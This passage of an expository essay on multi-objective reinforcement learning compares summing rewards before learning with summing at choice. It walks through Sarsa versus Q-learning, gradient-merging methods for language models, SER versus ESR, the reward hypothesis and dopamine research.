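Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s′, a).

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every evaluator with a positive weight. At the fork, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

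The overestimate can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or pursue one of two goals, each worth 1, and reaching either goal ends the task. With γ at 0.9, each evaluator predicts 0.9 for staying, because it assumes that the agent will pursue that evaluator's goal on the next step. Staying has a total of 1.8 and each goal has a total of 1, so the agent stays forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between food and water, but they note that choosing at random between equally good actions wouldn't help here, because the agent prefers staying to either goal.

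They found the same behavior in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with an evaluator for each of the 75 possible fruit locations. When each evaluator assumed its own best next action and γ was 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the center of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 removed the problem but made the evaluators short-sighted. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, these evaluators could no longer reliably detect distant fruit.

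### Learning from the action the agent takes

The repair is to use the same next action in every evaluator's target. Sarsa, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action, uses the action that the agent actually takes:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

If the animal always goes left at the fork, the water evaluator learns to predict no water from waiting. If it goes left half the time, both evaluators learn to predict 0.5. The two predictions add up to 1 in both cases, and the animal correctly prefers the marsh.

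| Option and method | Food | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, separate Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, Sarsa, always left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait, Sarsa, left half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marsh now | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Russell and Zimdars report that the agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy if every evaluator uses Sarsa, but not if they all use Q-learning. A proof by Laroche and colleagues for a close relative of Sarsa shows why. In their version, every evaluator's target uses the action that the arbitrator currently ranks highest, even if the agent explores by taking a different one. The evaluators' predictions for that action therefore add up to the highest sum available, which is what a single learner would use in its target.

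Under this scheme, the evaluators never need the total. The arbitrator computes a sum but passes back only the action it chose. The food evaluator can therefore keep predicting food alone, as long as it predicts the food that the whole agent will get.

The shared assumption about future behavior must also be good. Laroche and colleagues tested evaluators that all assumed the agent would act at random from the next step onwards. These evaluators' predictions can be added without creating attractors, because they all assume the same future behavior. But an agent that uses them avoids crossing a bridge, because an agent moving at random might fall off.

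The proof also requires every evaluator to see the whole state, which removes one advantage of separating them. Simpkins and Isbell give the example of a rabbit, a wolf and some food on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to handle 15,625 combinations of positions, while an evaluator that ignores either the wolf or the food has only 625. But without the wolf's position, the food evaluator can't predict when the arbitrator will run from the wolf, so it can't reliably predict the next action. Laroche and colleagues can't guarantee that learning will converge in this case, although it always did in their experiments. An approach that takes less computation is to solve each problem in isolation and add up the resulting values, which *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a rough approximation with no guarantee of optimality.

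Even with Sarsa, adding the evaluators' Q-values works well only if their rewards are in comparable units. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf-avoidance reward by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written that evaluator. The rabbit's performance fell because the sum now gave wolf avoidance too much weight, while the measure of performance stayed the same. In their alternative, the arbitrator ignores the size of the Q-values and learns which evaluator should choose the action in each state. This made the rabbit insensitive to the change of units. To learn this, the arbitrator needs its own reward, a single number that scores how well the rabbit is doing overall. The designer still has to supply that number, but no longer has to make the evaluators' rewards comparable.

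A strict order of priorities can also lead back to a single number. Rietz and colleagues forbid any action that falls too far short of the best one for any higher-priority task. They then add minus infinity to the value of every forbidden action and choose among the rest using the lowest-priority task's values. Each task still has its own learned Q-function, but the agent acts on a single function, and they derive a scalar reward that corresponds to it.

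### Training a policy

In an actor-critic system, the agent also has to train its actor, usually with a policy gradient. After the agent takes action a in state s, this method changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = ηA∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. The step size is η. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and the prediction error can serve as this measure. One number is enough for the advantage because the direction comes from the network, and A only determines whether the action becomes more or less likely and by how much.

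Giving the actor a list of advantages wouldn't help with a single action. The hungry animal that saw a fox and extra berries had errors of +2 for food and −2 for danger. These errors push the policy's parameters equally far in opposite directions, and no way of merging them can make the same action both more and less likely.

Separate advantages become useful when the agent averages over many actions. The food advantages may mainly favor more trips to the bush in the morning, while the danger advantages favor fewer trips near the fox's den. The average gradients for food and danger then point in different directions, and the designer can keep them separate. But the policy has only one set of parameters, so the training method still has to combine the gradients into one update. If it adds them with fixed weights, the result is the same as adding the advantages with those weights first.

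This equivalence can fail if the training method rescales the numbers, as methods for training language models often do. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with several rewards generally add them up before this step, which can erase useful differences. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same.

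The researchers instead rescale each reward separately and then add the results, so an answer that earns both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and coding, this worked better than standard GRPO. The method still combines the rewards into a single advantage for each answer before computing the gradient, but it does so after rescaling them.

Other methods compute a gradient for each reward and merge the gradients based on their directions. For example, a policy with only two parameters might have a gradient of (2, 0) for food and (−1, 1) for safety. These gradients conflict, because a step along either one makes the other outcome worse. The table shows the update under several rules. The last two columns give the predicted gain for a small step, up to a common factor.

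| Rule | Update | Gain in food | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Remove the conflict from both | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Give safety priority | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Give food priority | (2, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second rule, gradient projection, removes from each gradient the part that works against the other, then adds what remains. The two priority rules change only the lower-priority gradient, so giving food priority can still make the animal less safe. Multiple-gradient descent looks for a direction that improves every component. It picks the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which here has weights of 0.4 for food and 0.6 for safety.

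All of these updates are still weighted sums of the two gradients. Gradient projection, for example, gives food a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 2. An agent using a plain policy gradient would make the same update at this step if it had weighted its advantages by 1.5 and 2 before training. But these methods recalculate the weights from the gradients at every step.

Multiple-gradient descent stops when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, since no small step then improves every component. Those weights need not reflect anyone's priorities. Peitz and Hotegni point out that the user usually can't tell in advance which trade-off the method will reach, and they describe this as leaving the decision to chance.

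In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on a four-billion-parameter language model. The method uses projection when two gradients conflict and limits how far the larger one dominates when they don't. After training for helpfulness and safety, the model scored 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness. Three methods that combined the objectives earlier, as rewards or advantages, reached at most 5.17 and 6.46. Most of the improvement came from the rule for gradients that don't conflict.

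In mathematics, where the researchers prioritized correct answers over short ones, ORPG was the most accurate method on average. But its answers to one set of competition problems averaged 4,613 tokens, versus about 2,250 to 2,550 for the other three methods. Some of its accuracy gain may therefore come from a different balance between the two goals, although ORPG also did best on a measure that combines accuracy and length.

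### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes's 2021 proposal keeps the values separate but trains the policy on a total. He gave two reasons why an agent might need a single number. It has to compare possible thoughts, actions or plans to decide which is better, and since there are far too many possible thoughts to compare them all, it also has to learn which ones are worth considering. The likelihood that a thought comes up is a single number, so he concluded that the reward that trains it must be one too. He found both functions in the game-playing program AlphaZero, where one output of the network estimates the value of a position and another suggests promising moves.

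In Byrnes's design, the agent adds its separate values together when it compares options and adds its prediction errors together when it trains the policy. Byrnes expected it to behave exactly like an agent with a single reward, because only its internal representation would differ.

Byrnes's first reason is slightly too strong. A commenter pointed out that comparing options requires an ordering, which doesn't have to be numerical. Byrnes agreed but couldn't think of a practical scheme that was fundamentally different from scalars. The second reason holds for a single action, but over many actions an agent can merge separate gradients instead of adding the errors.

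Byrnes also considered making the policy multi-dimensional but rejected the idea because it would take several times the resources. He thought that in a brain it would be like building several neocortices in parallel, with no obvious way to interpolate between them. That objection applies to learning a separate policy for each reward. Methods such as ORPG avoid it by training only one policy, though they must compute an extra gradient for each additional reward.

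Byrnes himself discussed a drawback of training the policy on a total. Removing one component from the sum changes the agent's comparisons at once, but its policy still generates whatever that component used to reward. He imagined an alien that deletes someone's desire for admiration. The person would still think of making a joke but would find the idea unappealing and usually drop it. Byrnes considered this good enough for safety because he expected dangerous new plans to involve the value function. His argument depends on the agent consulting its values before it acts.

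### When only the policy is deployed

Most language models generate text without using a learned value function. For years, the standard way to train them on human feedback was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a policy and a value model together. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reported that most researchers and engineers deployed only the policy after training, and that developers usually didn't save or release the value model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't train a value model.

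The deployed policy computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system picks one. Separate evaluators may have helped shape those probabilities. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), for example, describes a reward model that scores answers on several aspects of alignment and combines the scores before GRPO training. But after training, the policy doesn't use those scores to choose tokens. The network may have learned internal features that track helpfulness or danger, but this kind of training doesn't require it to predict them separately. A developer therefore has no list of scores to reweight, and would have to change the policy or add something to it to change the priorities.

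This also affects the objection that an agent with several evaluators is really maximizing S(V). A deployed language model of this kind need not compute the values V or the function S. The values were combined during training, and the result helped shape the model's policy.

Developers can choose to keep the value model. Liu, Cohen and colleagues used one to search through possible continuations before choosing each token. When the task was to continue negative text in a positive way, or the reverse, the search raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points over sampling from the same policy. The value model still gave only one number for each piece of text, because PPO had trained it on a single reward.

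An agent can act on several values only if it learns them separately and uses them when it chooses. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents that do both. Some components of their values predict the results of particular kinds of behavior, and a user can hide any of these components while the agent makes decisions. Hiding one affects the agent's next choice because the agent acts by comparing values and has no separate policy that would need more training first.

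## When does the point of scalarization change what the agent does?

An agent that learns separate values and combines them only when it chooses an action can behave exactly like an agent that learned a single value. Whether it does depends mostly on the function that combines them.

### When the order makes no difference

Compare two agents that follow the same policy. One uses fixed weights wᵢ to add up its rewards before learning, and learns a single value, Q_w. The other learns a value Qᵢ for each reward and applies the same weights when it compares actions. If their predictions are exact, then for every state and action

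Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ,ₜ] = Q_w(s, a).

Here E is the average over possible futures, and rᵢ,ₜ is the reward of kind i after t steps. The middle step only changes the order of addition, which is allowed because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Both agents therefore compute the same total for every action and, if they break ties the same way, choose the same action. If they then improve their policies by switching to the actions with the highest totals, they get the same new policy, and the proof applies again.

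For example, suppose going to the berry bush exposes the hungry animal to danger at once, for a reward of (0, 0, −2), and yields (7.5, 1.25, 0) one step later. With γ = 0.8, the separate returns are (6, 1, −2), and their sum with weights (1, 0.5, 1) is 4.5. Applying the same weights to the rewards at each step first gives −2 and then 8.125, and the discounted return is again −2 + 0.8 × 8.125 = 4.5.

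The proof fails if any of its assumptions is false. If the weights change, an agent with separate values can apply the new weights at once, while a single learned value still reflects the old ones. If the evaluators discount at different rates, no fixed weights on the rewards will give the same totals. With a γ of 0.5 for food and 0.9 for danger, a point of food two steps ahead counts for 0.25 and a point of danger for 0.81, and the ratio changes with the delay. If the evaluators assume different future behavior, adding their predictions can overstate what the agent will get, as with the animal that waited for a fork in the path when it should have foraged in the marsh.

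The predictions also have to be exact, and in practice they rarely are. Two agents with neural networks will make different errors, so they may choose differently even if both use the same weighted sum. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of such errors. They simulated an agent choosing among ten policies for collecting undersea treasure, and first added the same amount to every prediction. A weighted sum still selected the right policy every time, because all the totals rose equally. A threshold rule often selected the wrong one even when the error was small, because a policy just below the threshold could now pass. When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum made mistakes too, though considerably fewer than the threshold rule.

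### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

The remaining assumption is that the score is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the animal's welfare depends only on whichever supply is scarcer, so that x units of food and y units of water score min(x, y). The animal can go to a marsh that reliably provides (4, 4), or follow an unfamiliar trail that is equally likely to lead to berries, (10, 0), or water, (0, 10).

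The animal can now evaluate the trail in two ways. If G is the list of returns and S is the scoring function, then

scalarized expected return (SER) = S(E[G])

expected scalarized return (ESR) = E[S(G)].

SER is the score of the average outcome, and ESR is the average of the scores of the separate outcomes.

| Option | Possible returns | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
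| Marsh | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The animal should take the trail under SER and go to the marsh under ESR. The two criteria always agree when the score is a weighted sum. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that the score under SER is typically concave, which favors balanced average outcomes. The trail's outcomes are balanced on average, although no single trip is balanced.

The right criterion depends on what the agent's trips are for. An animal that makes many trips and stores what it finds can rely on the average, but one that has to survive on a single trip can't. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a patient, who cares about the result of their own treatment rather than the average over all patients. A logistics company that makes many deliveries, however, may care about its average delivery time and fuel use.

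A designer can also apply a nonlinear function to the rewards at each step, before learning, and have the agent add up the resulting scores. Suppose the animal can choose berries, water or the marsh on each of two days, without discounting. Eating berries one day and drinking the other scores 0 each day, but the two-day return of (10, 10) scores 10. Two days at the marsh score 8 either way, as two daily scores of 4 or as a return of (8, 8). Even though nothing here is random, an animal whose designer built the minimum into the daily reward will therefore stay at the marsh, while one that scores the complete return will alternate between berries and water.

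Mertens and colleagues simulated a workplace in which all three ways of scoring seem reasonable, because a toxic substance can do harm through a single large dose, the total over a month or the average over many months. Each day, the agent assigned three employees to three tasks. The most toxic task exposed the most experienced employee to about 17.5 units a day and the least experienced to about 56. When it scored each day separately, the agent mostly kept employees on tasks that suited their skill. Under ESR, it moved them around so that each stayed near the monthly limit, though this sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, it protected the two more experienced employees and sacrificed the third. The researchers present this as an illustration, with three runs per criterion. They also used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, which may explain some of the differences.

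Nonlinear scores also make training harder. To improve SER, an agent has to weight each component's gradient by how much the score would rise if that component's average rose. If the score is the minimum, all the weight goes to the lower average. The agent has to estimate those averages from a limited number of trips, and because the score is nonlinear, the estimation errors don't cancel out, which biases the gradient. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the poor sample efficiency of earlier methods to this bias. It proposes an estimator for concave scores that needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the best policy, about as many as ordinary reinforcement learning.

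### Policies that no weighted sum selects

Now suppose berries, water and the marsh are three policies that always return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in food and water. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Let the weight of food be w and that of water 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The totals are 10w for berries, 10(1 − w) for water and 4 for the marsh. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so either berries or water scores at least 5, and the agent never chooses the marsh, whatever the weights.

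On a graph with food on one axis and water on the other, the marsh lies below the straight line between the other two policies. A weighted sum can only select policies on the outer edge of the plotted set, known as the convex hull, so it can't select the marsh. The minimum does select it, because it scores the marsh 4 and the other two policies 0.

Under SER, an animal that may choose at random can do better than the marsh by picking berries or water with equal chance before each trip. Its average return is then (5, 5), which is higher than the marsh's on both components. Missing the marsh is therefore a loss only if each trip has to go well or the policy has to be consistent.

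The Chebyshev distance can also select policies in a hollow. A designer picks an ideal point, such as (10, 10), and the agent looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. With both weights set to 1, the largest shortfall is 10 for berries, 10 for water and 6 for the marsh, so the agent chooses the marsh.

### Choosing afresh at each step

A function that ranks complete policies correctly can still lead an agent to the wrong choice if the agent applies it again at every step. In the example above, suppose the animal has already collected (6, 0) today and can now go to the marsh for (4, 4) or a pond for (0, 6). If it scores only what lies ahead, the marsh gets 4 and the pond 0. But its totals for the day would be (10, 4) after the marsh and (6, 6) after the pond, so it should go to the pond.

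To fix this, the agent can include the rewards received so far in its state and score them together with the predicted ones. Vamplew and colleagues point out that if the agent discounts its rewards, the state must also include the time step. The agent may reach the same place with the same running total after different numbers of steps, and its later rewards would then be discounted differently.

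Under SER, even this remedy can fail when outcomes depend on chance. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a task called Space Traders. A trader has to deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. It can take a safe but slow indirect path, a direct path where it may meet pirates, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails more often.

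| Path | Outward success | Outward time | Return success | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The times are averages that include failed attempts. The trader wants to take as little time as possible, provided that it completes at least 88% of its round trips. The best policy that doesn't choose at random goes out by the direct path and comes back by the indirect one. This policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average.

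An agent that applies the threshold at each step doesn't find this policy. At the far planet, it rules out the teleporter, whose success rate of 0.85 is too low. The direct and indirect paths both pass, and it chooses the direct one because it is faster. Its predictions at home therefore assume a direct return. With that return, the indirect path out has a success rate of 0.9 and a time of 19.9, the direct path 0.81 and 12.61, and the teleporter 0.765 and 6.715. Only the indirect path passes the threshold, so the agent goes out by the indirect path and returns by the direct one. This route succeeds no more often than the best policy and takes 5.4 units longer.

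The 88% threshold leaves room for one direct journey but not two. The agent should take the risk on the way out, where it saves an average of 6.5 units, but it considers the return journey first and uses up the allowance there to save 2.1. Adding the rewards so far to the state doesn't help, because every trader that reaches the far planet has received zero success reward up to then, and the time already spent adds equally to all its options. The running total also leaves out the traders that pirates stopped on the way out, which count towards the 88%.

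An ESR agent wouldn't have this problem, but its goal would be different. It would require every trip to meet the threshold, so it would take the indirect path both ways, averaging 22 units. Vamplew and colleagues suggest searching over complete policies instead of deciding each step in isolation. They also found that a trader could do better by choosing at random before each trip. A trader that takes the teleporter out and the indirect path back 65% of the time, and the indirect path both ways otherwise, succeeds on 90.25% of trips and averages 13.225 units. They note that some users may prefer a policy that varies less from trip to trip.

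Hollows in the Pareto front and stepwise choice may both have affected the results in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, November 2025). Shah and Jeewa trained agents on a task in which a submarine looks for treasure, with more valuable treasure farther away and a penalty for each move. The task has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, most of them in a hollow. They ran Q-learning with 11 settings of the weights, once with a weighted sum and once with the Chebyshev distance. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of many trade-offs at once and doesn't need weights.

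| Method | Solutions found (of 10) | Hypervolume (true front: 801.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev distance | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

As expected, the weighted sum found only the two extremes. The Chebyshev distance did little better, although it can in principle select solutions in a hollow. Shah and Jeewa saw both methods find more solutions during training and then lose them, and they suspect that each method favors certain regions. But they tried only 11 settings, and their agents scored only the predicted future, ignoring the moves already made, so the stepwise problem may have contributed. The results also show that a set of solutions can score well on hypervolume, a popular measure of how much of the space of outcomes the set covers, even when most solutions are missing. The weighted sum reached 97% of the true value with only two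 of the ten solutions.

In a larger task with three objectives and 64 weight settings, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev distance, reversing the earlier result. It found 12 solutions to the Chebyshev distance's 9, according to the paper's table (its text gives 14 and 11), and covered far more of the space. The true Pareto front for this task is unknown, and the task was too large for Pareto Q-learning. A nonlinear function therefore isn't always better at finding trade-offs, even though only a nonlinear function can select some of them.

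### What the averages leave out

Maximizing ESR is also difficult because an agent's evaluators normally predict averages. For the trail, they correctly learn to predict 5 for food and 5 for water. The agent then scores the trail 5 and prefers it to the marsh, although every trip along the trail scores 0. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) call this value-function interference.

They show that it can also happen in a world without chance. In their example, the score is twice the first return minus the product of the other two. An agent can reach a state with two equally good actions, one returning (7, −1, −5) and the other (7, −5, −1), and both scoring 9. If it breaks the tie at random, it learns an average return of (7, −3, −3) for going there, which scores 5. It therefore prefers another route that returns (8, −3, −3) and scores 7. Breaking ties at random is harmless with a weighted sum, because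 the average of two returns with the same weighted sum also has that sum.

When the agent always broke ties in favor of the same action, it ended up with the worse policy in 1,493 fewer runs, almost 30% of the total. Some runs still failed, probably because the action that looked best kept changing during learning, which also mixes different returns into one average.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn how likely each list of returns is, not just the average list. Evaluators that learn separately can't do this. Each could learn that its own return from the trail is 10 half the time and 0 half the time, but that would also be true of a trail that leads equally often to (10, 10) and (0, 0). The average score is 0 on the real trail and 5 on the other. To maximize ESR with a score like this, the agent has to learn which returns occur together.

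### One reward with a running total

A defender of the single reward can avoid interference altogether by giving the agent a running total of its rewards and paying it for every change in the score:

new reward = S(total after this step) − S(total before this step).

Without discounting, these differences add up to the score of the final total minus the starting score, so an agent that maximizes the expected sum of this reward also maximizes ESR. Mertens and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a larger state and a scalar reward can reproduce the optimal ESR policy in this way. The critic is therefore right that a wide range of nonlinear goals can fit into ordinary single-reward learning.

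This approach has its own drawbacks. If the animal eats 10 units of food and then drinks 4 units of water, it gets no reward for the food, because the minimum is still 0, and then 4 for the water. It has to work out that the earlier meal made the later reward possible. With a threshold, it may get no reward until its total crosses it. Separate evaluators would learn something from every meal and drink. The number of states also grows. If food and water each take whole-number values from 0 to 10, each location becomes 121 states. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent with only the scalar value can't learn several policies at once or explain its choices by pointing to separate predictions.

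The running total also doesn't solve the problem for SER, because the score of an average depends on how other trips turn out. A designer who already knows the best policy can still write a scalar reward for it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 when it doesn't, which works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. But this reward is useless for discovering the policy, and it doesn't represent the goal that made the policy the best one.

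### Which goals fit a single reward?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent such a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

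| Condition | Requirement | Case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | The animal that can't rank the bush and the stream |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The animal whose evaluators vote |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | SER with the minimum |
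| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | ESR with the minimum |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. A preference that meets them has a utility function, and the designer can reward the agent for each change in utility, as with the running total. That reward may depend on the agent's entire history, which a limited agent might not be able to remember. The fifth condition ensures that the latest experience is enough to determine the reward.

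These conditions also explain why a running total helps with ESR but not with SER. Under ESR, the animal meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because the value of water depends on what it has already eaten, which the running total records. On their own, (4, 0) and (0, 4) both score 0. After a meal of (10, 0), they bring the totals to (14, 0) and (10, 4), which score 0 and 4, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into one of 4.

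Under SER the animal violates independence. Berries alone and water alone both score 0, so independence requires an even chance of one or the other to be no better, but SER gives it 5. The space trader's threshold also leads it to violate independence. The trader prefers taking the indirect path both ways to teleporting out and taking the indirect path back, because the second plan succeeds only 85% of the time. But if it splits its trips evenly between the two plans, it succeeds 92.5% of the time and needs an average of only 15.25 units, so it prefers this mixture to always taking the indirect path. Bowling and colleagues give another example to show that a goal with such a constraint can violate both independence and continuity. They don't conclude that the reward hypothesis is true or false. A defender can still say that rational goals meet all the conditions, but has to argue for each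 one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a stricter result for goals that rank policies by their average returns, with the states and the discount factor kept fixed. A single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward can't reproduce a strict order of priorities, a rule that maximizes the lowest return, or a rule that maximizes one return once another passes a threshold. Their result is close to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individual utilities into a group's utility.

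The proof concerns the ranking of all policies, not only which one comes first. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward can make almost any single policy optimal, but they argue that learning systems rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the others correctly too. They also show that, if γ is at least 0.5, no reward on the same states can make an agent risk-averse by making its return a concave function of the original return. Such a reward can exist if only one history leads to each state. Skalse and Abate consider that exception impractical, because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward. If the state includes a running total, however, the designer needs only the scoring function.

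Some instructions depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable scalar reward for this instruction exists in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them. To write such a reward, the designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return.

A designer might want to give up some of these conditions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop continuity by supposing that one outcome is so bad that no gain can justify any chance of it. The agent then needs a lexicographic rule, which compares actions first by the probability of avoiding that outcome and then, if those are equal, by the expected utility if it is avoided. Unlike the space trader's rule, this one works when applied step by step. They prove that, under a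 condition similar to discounting, an agent that always takes the action whose exact values rank highest under this rule follows an optimal policy from every starting state. They concede that few practical goals may rule out trade-offs so completely, and that a simple scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of single rewards in engineering has more to do with computation than with expressiveness, since rewards that depend only on the latest experience fit easily into existing planning and learning algorithms.

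*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the reward hypothesis isn't refuted just because animals have several drives, even if the weights of those drives change with the animal's condition. According to the paper, the real difficulty comes from drives that act as minimum requirements, because the body has lethal limits. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit faces the same kind of constrained problem as the space trader.

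## Do brains learn one value or several?

The designer of an artificial agent decides where it combines its rewards, but researchers studying animals have to infer this from behavior and recordings of neurons. Most of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that a small group of midbrain neurons releases over large areas of the brain. One of its main targets is the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps animals learn and select actions.

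### One error for the whole striatum

In the classic account, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same prediction error, and the striatum uses it to learn a single value. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this account to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who found that many dopamine neurons in macaques behaved like the error δ in temporal-difference learning. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. They didn't respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when such a reward didn't arrive.

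Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. Once a rat knows that one cue predicts food, it normally learns little about a second cue that appears with the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the second cue.

An animal needs a common scale to choose between food and water, but it could still learn from separate errors, as artificial agents can. The need for a common scale had seemed to be another reason to expect a single error, because an error on that scale is one number.

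The recordings never completely fitted the classic account. Even in the 1997 experiments, only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved like δ. Researchers have since found that neurons projecting to different regions respond differently, and that those projecting to the ventral striatum, especially its nucleus accumbens, match δ best. Even there, dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) say the original account is probably too simple. They argue that a more general kind of prediction error can explain the ramps, the responses to sights and movements, and dopamine's influence on the choice of action. They think other findings seem to need a different explanation.

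Few experiments have directly tested how dopamine affects value. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) points out that most earlier experiments with artificial stimulation measured changes in behavior, not in the values that downstream neurons represent.

### A value for each need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by the animal's current needs. Their model has three parts. First, the reward in a situation x is a weighted sum,

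r(x) = Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(x),

where rᵢ might be the amount of food and mᵢ the animal's hunger. Second, each value Vᵢ learns from its own prediction error δᵢ by the usual temporal-difference rule, with rᵢ as its reward. Third, when the animal evaluates a situation, it uses its needs at that moment:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x).

In the terms used for artificial agents, this is scalarizing at choice. If the needs, which act as weights, never change and the predictions are exact, the total equals the value that an ordinary single-reward learner would reach. An experimenter therefore has to change a need to tell the two kinds of learner apart by their choices.

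Millidge and colleagues illustrate the model with a room of 36 squares that contains three objects, each giving a different kind of reward. An agent wanders at random and learns three values for every square, one for each kind of reward. With equal weights, their sum matches the value learned by a single-reward agent. If the second object then loses half its worth and the third loses all of it, the agent can change the weights to (1, 0.5, 0) and immediately get a new total for every square.

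In a second simulation, the object that was valuable changed from time to time. The agent adapted faster than a single-reward learner but still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute the need for retraining to imprecise values after limited experience. Another likely reason is that a learned value depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, and that behaviour changes when its priorities change.

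The model takes the needs as given. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain could set each mᵢ in proportion to the body's ideal level of something minus its current level. The weight for salt would then be negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little.

### The salt experiment

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested the model in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid briefly into the cage. One lever, together with a sound, signaled that a tube would deliver water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever signaled sugar water, and a third signaled nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against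 the opposite wall.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been in this condition. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water, and the rats approached it the first time, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behavior towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't made every lever more attractive.

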